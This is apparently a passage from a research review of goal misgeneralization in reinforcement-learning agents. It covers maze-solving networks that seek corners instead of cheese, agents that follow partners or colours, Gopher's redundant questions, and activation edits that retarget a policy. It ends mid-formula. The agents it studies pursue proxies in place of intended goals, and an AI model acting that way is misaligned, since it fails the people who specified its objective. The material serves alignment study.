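The game displays the keys the agent is holding in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those displayed keys and left chests unopened. This looks like a perceptual trigger, in which seeing a picture of a key makes the agent approach it, even when the agent already has the key. An agent that valued keys only as a means to open chests should have gone to the chests.

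The agent's attempts to reach the keys in the display are weaker evidence for context-bound heuristics than they seem. An agent whose single goal was to collect keys, and which mistook the display for part of the maze, would do the same. The network also has no memory and chooses each move from the current picture alone. It can't notice that it has been failing to reach the same key for fifty steps, so its persistence isn't evidence of how fixed its goal is. A tester could move the display to another corner or remove it. If the agent followed the display, that would confirm that the display drives the behaviour. Learning whether the agent treats every visible key alike would take a further test, such as a real key sealed behind walls.

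### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere, so position gave no clue to the goal. In the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. When the mouse could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This suggests that it had learned to seek yellow things.

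Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. On these figures, a mouse with no preference would reach the gem 65% of the time if it went to the visible object when there was only one and picked at random when both or neither were visible. Colour therefore has to explain only the increase from 65% to 89%, rather than from 50% to 89%.

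They rebuilt the maze with pure colours, a 5-by-5 grid and no dead ends, so that both objects were always visible. Then they trained 100 agents that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that sets a network's starting weights and its sequence of training mazes. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. Since an agent on its way to one object steps on the other about 20% of the time, they treated choosing one object 80% of the time as a full preference.

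Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, and most were still good at finding objects. A tester who used only the red line would have concluded that the agents cared about colour, but one who used only the green line would have concluded that many cared about shape.

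The explanation seems to be how computers store images. The network receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so a network can find a yellow line using either of the first two. If it relies on the green grid, it can't detect a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem, the only target it can detect.

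Under this account, an agent that relies on the green grid should prefer a green line to a red one, and the yellow gem to the red line. With black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between the red and green lines, though many had no strong preference. Their choices in that test accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the test of the yellow gem against the red line (R² = 0.56). This kind of evidence can support a single proxy, since one description of an agent connects its choices in two different tests. But almost half of the variation is unexplained, and both tests vary the same things, the colours and shapes of objects.

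Agent-8894, named after its seed, contradicts the account. It preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. One fixed trade-off could still describe it. Suppose it values the line shape at 3 and brightness in the green grid at 2. The green line is then worth 5, the red line 3 and the gem 2. These made-up numbers were chosen to fit choices already seen, so to be evidence for a fixed trade-off they would need to predict a new choice, such as a red line over a green gem.

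Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected another batch of agents to agree with one another, because they had learned to reach a red line on a black background, which appears in only one grid. When offered a yellow line or a red gem, these agents split roughly evenly, and the paper doesn't include an explanation. Of 512 other agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A few agents needed just 38 steps on average, instead of 96, to reach objects they couldn't see, so they must have had a way of searching that didn't depend on seeing the goal.

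Two networks that differ only in their random seed can learn different proxies, so in all of these experiments, results from one network can't fill in the gaps for another. Evidence that an agent pursues one proxy across many changed environments has to come from testing the same trained network in each of them.

### Changing a condition by degrees

Shah and colleagues call a goal consistent with a model in a given setting if the model does well at it there without further training. Many goals can be consistent with the model in training, and a different set can be consistent with it in a test. By this definition, a goal belongs to the model across all settings only if it is consistent with the model in each of them. Researchers narrow the list of candidate goals by adding settings.

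One of their examples shows that misgeneralization can come from an objective that is unified by construction. An assistant learns to book flights by searching for weights on cost, number of stops and night travel that reproduce a customer's past choices. The customer's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. In training, the customer chose a non-stop night flight with a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight with a cost of 4. The true weights score these −10 and −12, while the learned ones score them 9 and 1, so both pick the non-stop flight. But when all the options are non-stop, the assistant books an expensive night flight. It applies the same three weights in every case, and chooses wrongly when they favor a different flight than the customer's weights do.

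Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on evaluating sums such as j + o − 6 after asking a user for the unknown values. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, all with two unknowns. They then gave it sums with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random prompts for each number. Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly, which rules out the proxy "ask two questions". When there were no unknowns, it asked redundant questions, such as what the value of 6 was. The proxy "ask at least once, then answer" fits every case. So does "ask for each unknown, and if there are none, ask about a number", which is closer to a habit with an exception. Gopher picked up the behaviour from its prompt, so the result may not carry over to goals that a network acquires through training.

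In a 3D simulation, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know. During training, a partner bot often walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with one that moved at random and with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order, and the agent still followed. With the anti-expert, it did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. Nobody had set out to create this failure, unlike most of the other failures. "Follow the partner" fits the agent's behaviour with several partners of different quality, but so does "go wherever the partner has been". Turning the agent's view upside down made it get stuck, which is a loss of capability, so only the changes to the partner were informative.

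A switch in behaviour isn't by itself evidence for separate heuristics. In one gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point for each collision with a monster, and a shield destroys a monster on contact. The best policy collects shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards, so one objective produces what looks like two drives. Agents that trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step tests, after the monsters had gone, they collected more shields and fewer apples than agents that trained on 200 steps, though fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would. A fixed but mistaken value for shields could produce this, and so could a shield habit that weakens as the grid looks less like training. A tester could distinguish these explanations by placing a shield and an apple at various distances on grids with no monsters, and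 checking whether a single relative value for shields and apples explains all the choices.

In the second gridworld, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. Shah and colleagues measured how readily it chopped with one to ten trees standing, on a scale where 0 matches random movement and 1 matches chopping as fast as possible. Midway through training, it chopped even when one to three trees remained, and wiped them out in most copies of the game. By the end of training, its score was near zero with up to six trees and rose sharply from seven. Both "chop if there are at least seven" and "get as many trees as possible in the long run" fit this behavior. Changing the number of trees can't distinguish them, and slowing the regrowth may not either, because an agent with the long-run goal might still believe that trees grow back at the old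 rate.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formally define which levels separate a proxy from the true goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible reward under the true goal. If the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

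They then prove when ordinary training can go wrong. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be how far below the best average reward training may stop, with rewards between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, training could accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in the new environment. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average reward, so training could accept it when ε is at least 0.01. The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to find such a policy.

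Their remedy uses *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy gets in a level and the best it could have got:

regret(π, level) = best possible reward in the level − reward of π in the level

Training then includes an adversary that looks for levels with high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese far from the corner have high regret, so the mouse trains on more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its reward will be within ε of the best reward in any new mix of levels from the same space.

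Results in three gridworlds depended heavily on the environment. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in a maze where cheese usually lay on a dish. When these levels made up 1% of training in the corner maze, all the regret-based methods taught the intended goal. The strongest method, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, did so in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. The same kind of adversary did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when it used a rougher estimate of the best reward.

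The definition helps with testing as well as training because it applies to any pair of goals. A level that separates the coin from the end of the level may not separate the end of the level from a habit of moving right. To claim that one of four candidate descriptions fits an agent, a tester needs levels that separate it from each of the other three. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the definition for one pair in each environment, which is enough for their purpose.

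In one analysis of that change, they fixed the walls and starting point of a corner maze, put the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn, and recorded the mouse's reward. As they raised the share of distinguishing levels or used stronger adversaries, the mouse reached the cheese on more squares. At intermediate settings it reached the cheese on some squares but not others, so neither "cheese" nor "corner" would describe its behavior in every maze. Different drives could be taking over depending on where the cheese is, but a mouse with fixed values for the cheese, the corner and the length of the walk would also reach the cheese on only some squares. These results come from one seed of eight and include only reward, so they don't show where the mouse went when it failed.

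### How far any one agent has been tested

None of these agents has been shown to pursue the same proxy across many different kinds of change. For each agent, the table gives the number of changes it faced and an alternative description that predicts the same behaviour.

| Agent | Changes | Proxy that fits | Rival that fits as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin in a new place; permeable end wall | Get as far right as possible | Press right and clear obstacles |
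| Cheese maze | Cheese in a new place | Reach the top-right corner | Head up and right along open paths |
| Yellow-line maze | New objects | Reach yellow things | Reach whatever is bright in one colour grid |
| Keys and Chests | More keys than chests | Collect as many keys as possible | Collect keys first, then open chests |
| Sphere-visiting agent | Random partner; anti-expert partner | Follow the partner | Go where the partner has been |
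| Gopher | Zero, one or three unknowns | Ask at least once, then answer | Ask for each unknown, or about a number if there are none |

The CoinRun agent comes closest to pursuing the same proxy throughout, since one simple description fit its behavior under two different kinds of change. That is some evidence for a single proxy, but two changes are few, and a habit would have produced the same behavior in both. The other agents each faced only variations of one kind of change. Langosco and colleagues say that showing a plausible proxy was enough, since they only set out to demonstrate that goal misgeneralization happens.

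The same results don't support the view that agents have many context-bound heuristics either. The inventory keys and Agent-8894 fit that view fairly well, but each also fits a single objective with a mistaken belief or an unexpected trade-off. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test the same trained network under many changes. Shah and colleagues proposed something similar in 2022, measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause misgeneralization once they vary. Testing on that scale has since become practical, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 new environments.

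## Why does one maze-solving network seek the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others?

Langosco and colleagues trained several maze networks, each with a different-sized region where the cheese could appear. For one of them, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, this network sends the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that the network pursues several goals and that features of the maze determine which one. If so, it is a small example of context-bound heuristics. But a fixed trade-off between the cheese and the corner, which counts as a single objective, could produce the same split.

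### The decision square

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. It outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying still, and the game samples the mouse's move from these. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps. The mouse earned 10 points when it reached the cheese, and the game then ended.

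Running to the corner would not have reliably earned this reward, because the mouse still had to find the cheese within the 5-by-5 region. A commenter made this point in response to an earlier blog post on the same network, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). So training must have taught the network something about cheese, at least near the corner.

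The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and the corner are the same at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

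### Predicting where the mouse will go

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of the maze. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃)))

Each x is a feature of the maze, such as a distance, and each b is a weight that the regression fits to the data. A negative weight on a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is larger.

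The regression analysis started with 11 features, many of which overlap, making the weights hard to interpret. For example, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886. When features are this similar, a regression can give one of them a weight with the wrong sign and compensate with another. The final regression therefore used only the three features whose weights stayed negative in every combination tried. It predicted the outcome in held-out mazes 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

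| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner | 75.9% |
| Without the steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network's goal depends on context, because if the network picked its goal at random, the maze would not predict its choice. The regression rules out pure chance, but a mouse with a fixed trade-off between the cheese and the corner would be predictable too.

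### A single objective with discounting

Reinforcement learning usually *discounts* future rewards, so that a reward is worth less the more steps it takes to reach. Suppose that a mouse assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and that each step multiplies the value of whatever lies ahead by γ, a number slightly below 1. At the decision square, it should go to the cheese when

V_cheese × γ^(steps to cheese) > V_corner × γ^(steps to corner)

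A hypothetical mouse that values the cheese at 1 and the corner at 2, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, goes to the cheese whenever the cheese is at least 7 steps closer than the corner. An observer could predict many of the mouse's choices from distances alone.

If discounting explains the behavior, only the number of steps to the cheese should matter, so cheese just behind a wall should be no more attractive than cheese the same number of steps away across the maze. Shard theory predicts a difference, because a drive that training reinforced when the cheese was nearby might also become stronger when the cheese merely looks close. Turner proposed testing this before the project began, and Turner and colleagues report that they had predicted the effect of apparent closeness. This is therefore one of the few tests in this literature that can distinguish between the two explanations.

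The regression found the effect, but it is small. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When Turner and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs, this distance was no longer predictive in some regressions, and they couldn't explain why. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 of the networks, with training regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. The weight on this distance was zero in three networks and positive in one. Some variation is expected because each regression used only about 550 mazes, but the other two features had negative weights in all 13 networks.

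The better evidence against discounting comes from the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, the most useful of the three features. The mouse is less likely to go for the cheese when it is far from the corner. Steps alone can't explain this, because the weight on this distance stays negative when the regression includes the number of steps from the cheese to the decision square and to the corner. For example, Turner and colleagues show a maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. A discounting mouse should find the second cheese at least as attractive, since that cheese is closer and the corner is probably farther away.

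However, discounting may still explain part of the behaviour. Because there is only one route between any two squares, the walk from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so

steps from cheese to corner = steps from decision square to cheese + steps from decision square to corner

The number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a negative weight when used alone but a positive weight in the regression with six features. Mini and colleagues treat such reversals as a sign that a feature has no meaningful influence. But if the steps to the cheese stay the same, a longer walk from the cheese to the corner means a longer walk from the decision square to the corner. A mouse that discounts distant rewards would then be more likely to choose the cheese, consistent with the positive weight. A reader of the blog post suggested a similar explanation, based on effort,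 for a positive weight that had puzzled Turner and colleagues. The features overlap so much that the positive weight is weak evidence of discounting, but this explanation is a reason not to dismiss the reversal as an artifact.

### Which single objectives remain

The simplest single objective that fits is one in which cheese has more value the closer it is to the corner. The network could plausibly have learned this, because every cheese that earned a reward in training was near the corner. This objective would explain why the distance from the cheese to the corner predicts so well whether the mouse goes for the cheese, and why the mouse made the longer detour but not the shorter one. It also adds only one condition to "get the cheese", so it would not need revising for every new maze.

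A single objective and a set of context-bound drives predict different choices when the tester moves the mouse but leaves the maze unchanged. If the network has a single objective, the cheese and the corner each have a fixed value, and those two values and the number of steps should explain the mouse's choices from every square. If it has context-bound drives, the pull of the cheese could grow as the mouse gets closer in a way that no fixed pair of values would reproduce. Researchers could check this without new training, because the network gives move probabilities for every square of a maze.

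The remaining effect, that of the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese, might come from limits on the network's perception rather than from its goals. The picture shows the whole maze, but a convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring parts of the picture. Information about a distant cheese therefore needs more layers to reach the part of the network that represents the mouse's surroundings, and it may have less influence there. A mouse with one goal that perceives distant cheese poorly could then behave like a mouse that wants the cheese less when it is farther away.

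### Is the rest noise?

The three features reduce the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. The remaining errors could come from features missing from the regression or from randomness in the mouse's moves. If the network chose the cheese with 80% probability in some mazes and 20% in the others, even someone who knew these probabilities exactly would predict only 80% of outcomes correctly. So 82.4% accuracy could be close to the best possible or well short of it. Running each maze many times would show how much of the error is random. At least some of it is not random, because the regression with six features reached 84.1%.

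Randomness could also create a distance effect even if the mouse has no preference for nearer cheese. If the mouse took the right step toward the cheese 98% of the time and one wrong step ended the attempt, it would reach a cheese 5 steps away 90% of the time, but one 25 steps away only 60% of the time. A real mouse can often recover from a wrong step, so the effect would be smaller. Mini and colleagues tested whether the number of steps affects the decision itself by editing a maze to lengthen the walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The network became far less likely to choose the cheese at the decision square, so walking distance matters there.

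### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues also examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a picture. About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 of these numbers, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16 called *channels*. They found 11 channels whose positive values moved when the cheese moved. In channel 55, for example, the numbers are positive at the position of the cheese and negative elsewhere.

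The researchers used a causal intervention called *resampling* to test whether these channels matter. While the network processed one maze, they replaced the values in the 11 channels with the values from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should change the mouse's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

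The 11% means that the channels also carry something besides the position of the cheese. In a second measurement, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in move probabilities over every square of 30 mazes. Resampling the cheese channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place. For 11 other randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. The difference for the cheese channels is in the expected direction, but Turner thought it was a bit smaller than it should be if these channels depended only on the cheese.

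These results count against the extreme view that the network has only reflexes and represents no goal. They don't show how many goals it has, because a mouse with a single objective would also need to represent where the cheese is.

### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position of a square they chose. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned this value by hand on one maze, but it also worked in others.

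To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and computed the *normalized path probability*. For a direct path of t steps, this is

P_path = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

where each p is the probability that the network gives to the next move on the path. It is an average probability per step, so it doesn't automatically fall for longer paths. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These numbers are less impressive than they sound. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would walk straight to a target 10 steps away less than 3% of the time, although it might still get there after some wrong turns. Putting a real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

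Retargeting also works less well for squares far from the usual route between the bottom-left and top-right corners. Turner guessed a success rate of about 50% for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. Even so, the edits made the mouse more likely to reach the target, however far the target was from that route.

Partial retargeting counts against a single objective of reaching the cheese, because a mouse with only that goal should go wherever the edit places the cheese, if it can find the way. It also counts against a cheese drive that switches off completely away from the usual route, because the edits still had some effect there. The results would fit a cheese drive that weakens gradually away from that route, or a fixed trade-off between the cheese and the corner, since a target far from the corner has to outweigh the corner's pull.

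The network may also lack the skill to reach some squares. In training it only had to travel up and to the right, so it may not be able to navigate to the bottom right, whatever its objective. The experiment can't distinguish a weak tendency to seek a square from an inability to reach it, because removing the cheese doesn't remove the network's tendency to go to the corner.

### Belief or motivation

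A reader of the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that he would count a change in where the agent thinks the cheese is as a change to its cheese-seeking motivation. But the difference between belief and motivation matters for working out how many objectives the network has. If the edit changes only a belief, the mouse is pursuing the same goal in a new place, as a mouse with a single objective would.

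Another experiment supports the belief interpretation. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations for a maze with the cheese and for the same maze without it, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese in 100 mazes. In many cases it behaved just as if the cheese had been removed. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did nothing, as we would expect if it means "there is cheese here", because the network already has that information when the cheese is visible.

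They built a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with one where the mouse could reach a point farther up. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector together, both effects appeared. So the influences of the cheese and the corner are at least partly separate inside the network. That fits two independent drives, but a single objective that adds a value for the cheese to a value for the corner would also have separate parts.

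Some of the channels may offer better evidence for context-bound drives. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. One reply to the reader's question proposed that each channel starts a slightly different computation, which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. If so, the network has several cheese drives with different triggers. This remains a guess, because Turner and colleagues said they did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses these channels.

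### From a destination to a direction

Later in 2023, a participant in the ARENA training programme looked for the part of the network that determines which way the mouse moves. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* describes how the participant compared the network's activations on two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the mouse must go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed a lot. They summed to about 36 when the way to the cheese was up and to no more than about 10 when it was in another direction.

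The participant then collected decision squares where this sum was above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, up led to the cheese in 99.5% of 1,000 mazes, and the mouse went up almost every time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of 1,000 mazes, but up led to the cheese in only 39% of them and to the corner in the rest. Decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region, which may account for part of the difference.

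To test whether the channel causes the mouse to go up, the participant set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from 40%. A channel for "right" works almost the same way as channel 121. The participant suggests that many such components each push the mouse in one direction and that the last layers add up these pushes. A commenter noted that this resembles shard theory's picture of contextually activated drives.

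Adding up pushes doesn't require the drives to depend on context, since a fixed trade-off can also be a weighted sum. The last layers seem to respond to channel 121 in the same way in both kinds of maze. The difference arises earlier, where something makes the channel respond to the corner when the cheese is far from the corner. The mouse's behavior could also come from a single goal. In training, a high value in channel 121 meant that the way to the cheese was up. If the rest of the network still uses it as that signal, the mouse only has the goal of getting the cheese and is wrong about the way there. The cheese channels halfway through the network make this less likely, since they hold the correct position, but later layers could still lose or misuse that information.

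### How far the case generalizes

This network is tiny compared with the AI systems that people worry about. Gopher, the language model that asked redundant questions about sums, has 80,000 times as many parameters. One could argue that a small network without memory has to rely on rough cues, such as how close the cheese looks, and that a more capable one would learn to search for the cheese and always go to it. One could also argue that the training mazes were too similar, and that a little more variety would have produced a network that consistently seeks the cheese.

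Mini and colleagues also tested other networks from the same series. Even the one trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region, in mazes of at most 25 by 25, was less likely to reach the cheese when it was farther from the corner, so the pattern doesn't depend on a very small training region. More varied training might still change the pattern. That network never had to find cheese at the bottom left or bottom right of a large maze, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did get agents to seek the cheese by training them on enough mazes where it was away from the corner.

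The objection about size is harder to answer. The network's skill in training suggests that it was not too small for the task, but a larger network with memory could generalize differently from the same mazes. Running the same regression on such a network would test this. If the objection is right, straight-line distances should no longer matter. The many agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* are also convolutional networks that solve small mazes, so they can show how training affects goals but not how much larger networks behave.

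## Does one ranking describe an agent's choices among objects it was never trained on?

The agents described so far each faced only a few kinds of test. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young gave every agent 276 tests, each a choice between two objects in a maze. They asked whether the choices have *coherence*, meaning that a single ranking of the objects predicts them, including choices not used to fit the ranking. A competent agent with a unified objective should make coherent choices, so incoherence would count against that hypothesis. Coherence is harder to interpret, because simple reflexes can also produce it.

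### Agents trained to reach a coloured shape

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent is a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters that picks each move from a picture of the maze. A training maze contains one goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent earns 1 point for reaching it and loses 0.1 for every other step. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

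The training goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then copied these agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a second goal, which was red or black and had any of the four shapes. This produced 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total, which they used to study how preferences relate to training. Other agents, trained with a distractor object that earned no reward, bring the total to 298.

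The 24 test objects included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. An agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

The training reward didn't determine these choices. An agent trained on red crosses never had to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, so it could have been seeking either the color or the shape, as in the yellow-line maze that Langosco and colleagues built.

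### One score per object

Brown and Young give each object a score and assume that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score_A − score_B)))

This is the *logistic function* of the difference, and an agent whose choices fit it is *Boltzmann-rational*. If two objects have equal scores, the agent picks each 50% of the time. If their scores differ by 1, it picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time.

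As a made-up example, suppose an agent chooses a cross over a ring 70% of the time and a ring over a diamond 80% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 1. Under the formula, these odds multiply, so the agent should choose the cross over the diamond by about 9.3 to 1, or 90% of the time. Scores of 0 for the diamond, 1.39 for the ring and 2.23 for the cross reproduce all three figures. If the agent chose the cross over the diamond only 60% of the time, these scores would still rank the objects correctly but would overstate that preference. If it chose the diamond over the cross more than half the time, its choices would form a cycle that no scores could fit.

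Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted scores to three groups with the Elo method used for chess ratings, and predicted the choices in the fourth. They repeated this with each group held out in turn. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. This *directional accuracy* excludes pairs where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points, since the favourite in a near-tie means little.

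Some of the remaining 10% may come from agents that are perfectly consistent. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a case where a clear order exists but the Elo method gets it wrong. In maze terms, suppose the cross beats both the ring and the diamond 55% of the time, and the ring beats the diamond 95% of the time. The cross is the favourite in both its pairs. But the ring's winning shares add up to 1.40 and the cross's only to 1.10, so the fitted scores rank the ring first and wrongly predict that it is the favourite against the cross.

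Other errors probably come from small counts. The agents typically didn't pursue most objects, so in many pairs an agent reaches either object only occasionally, and its apparent favourite may depend on a handful of the 100 episodes.

### What should 89.73% be compared with?

The obvious baseline for directional accuracy is 50%, because if a coin flip decided an agent's favourite separately for each pair, scores fitted to some pairs would not help predict the others. Brown and Young's baseline gets 0%, but that figure shouldn't be used as the floor, because their predictor gives every outcome the same probability and so never names a favourite.

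For decades, economists have tested whether a person's purchases at different prices could come from maximizing one utility function, and compared the pass rate with that of simulated shoppers. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), between 23% and 68% of simulated data sets passed, depending on how the experimenters generated them. A person who passed such a test might therefore not have any stable preferences.

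How demanding a consistency test looks also depends on how the simulated subjects choose. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports that 99.9% of simulated subjects failed when they chose at random. When their choices were drawn from GPT's own, only 8% to 26% failed, compared with more than 95% when they were drawn from human choices. GPT's choices were probably so alike that most mixtures of them passed.

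The maze agents may also share a preference. If crosses attract almost every agent, a ranking with crosses at the top will predict many choices without revealing much about the individual agent. A useful baseline would score the objects by how often all the *other* agents chose them. Brown and Young don't report one, but some of their other figures help. A method that uses only an agent's last training goal names the favourite in about 72% of two-way choices, and their best method of this kind, which uses the agent's whole training history, does so in 79%. Scores fitted to an agent's own choices do so in about 90%, a gain of 18 points over using the last goal alone, compared with 40 points over a coin flip.

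### What the rankings have in common

Brown and Young measured how much an agent values a feature by averaging the scores of all objects that have it. Some features affected the rankings much more than others, with the cross the most influential and black, the colour of the walls, the least. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although earlier experiments found agents that sought a colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

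Agents kept the values they learned in the first stage of training through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and also valued crosses. To check that the first stage was responsible, Brown and Young compared each such agent with agents whose training differed only in the feature of interest. A feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher in these agents than in agents that had never trained on it.

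An agent's existing values can also keep it from learning new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to like red more, but it valued the cross shape far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The training curves suggest that this happens when the agent already earns reward under the new goal. Reward usually drops when the goal changes and then recovers quickly, but for some agents it didn't drop because they already went to objects that shared a feature with the new goal, which left training little to correct. Similarly, animals learn little about a new signal for food when an old signal already predicts the food.

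Blocking makes the order of training matter when two goals share a feature. Agents often valued the cross shape much less when it appeared in the second goal rather than the first. When the goals shared no features, the order made no strong difference.

Persistence does little to separate the two hypotheses. It counts against the idea that the second stage replaces one objective with another, but an agent with a single objective could value all four features at once, and an agent with separate drives could add a second drive and keep the first. Without distractors, the second-stage mazes also contained no blue diamonds, so no reward signal directly discouraged the old values. A stronger test would put the old goal in the new mazes as a distractor. If the agent stopped going to blue diamonds there but still went to them in mazes without a red cross, that would suggest a drive tied to context.

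### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone, with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

The ten numbers determine a value for each of the ten features (four colours and six shapes), and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. When an agent meets objects A and B, the predicted chance that it reaches A first is

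exp(v_A) / (1 + exp(v_A) + exp(v_B))

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. With a single goal, as in most training mazes, the chance of reaching it is P = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)).

The simulated training then takes 100 small steps that increase

J = P + τ · h(P), with h(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P)

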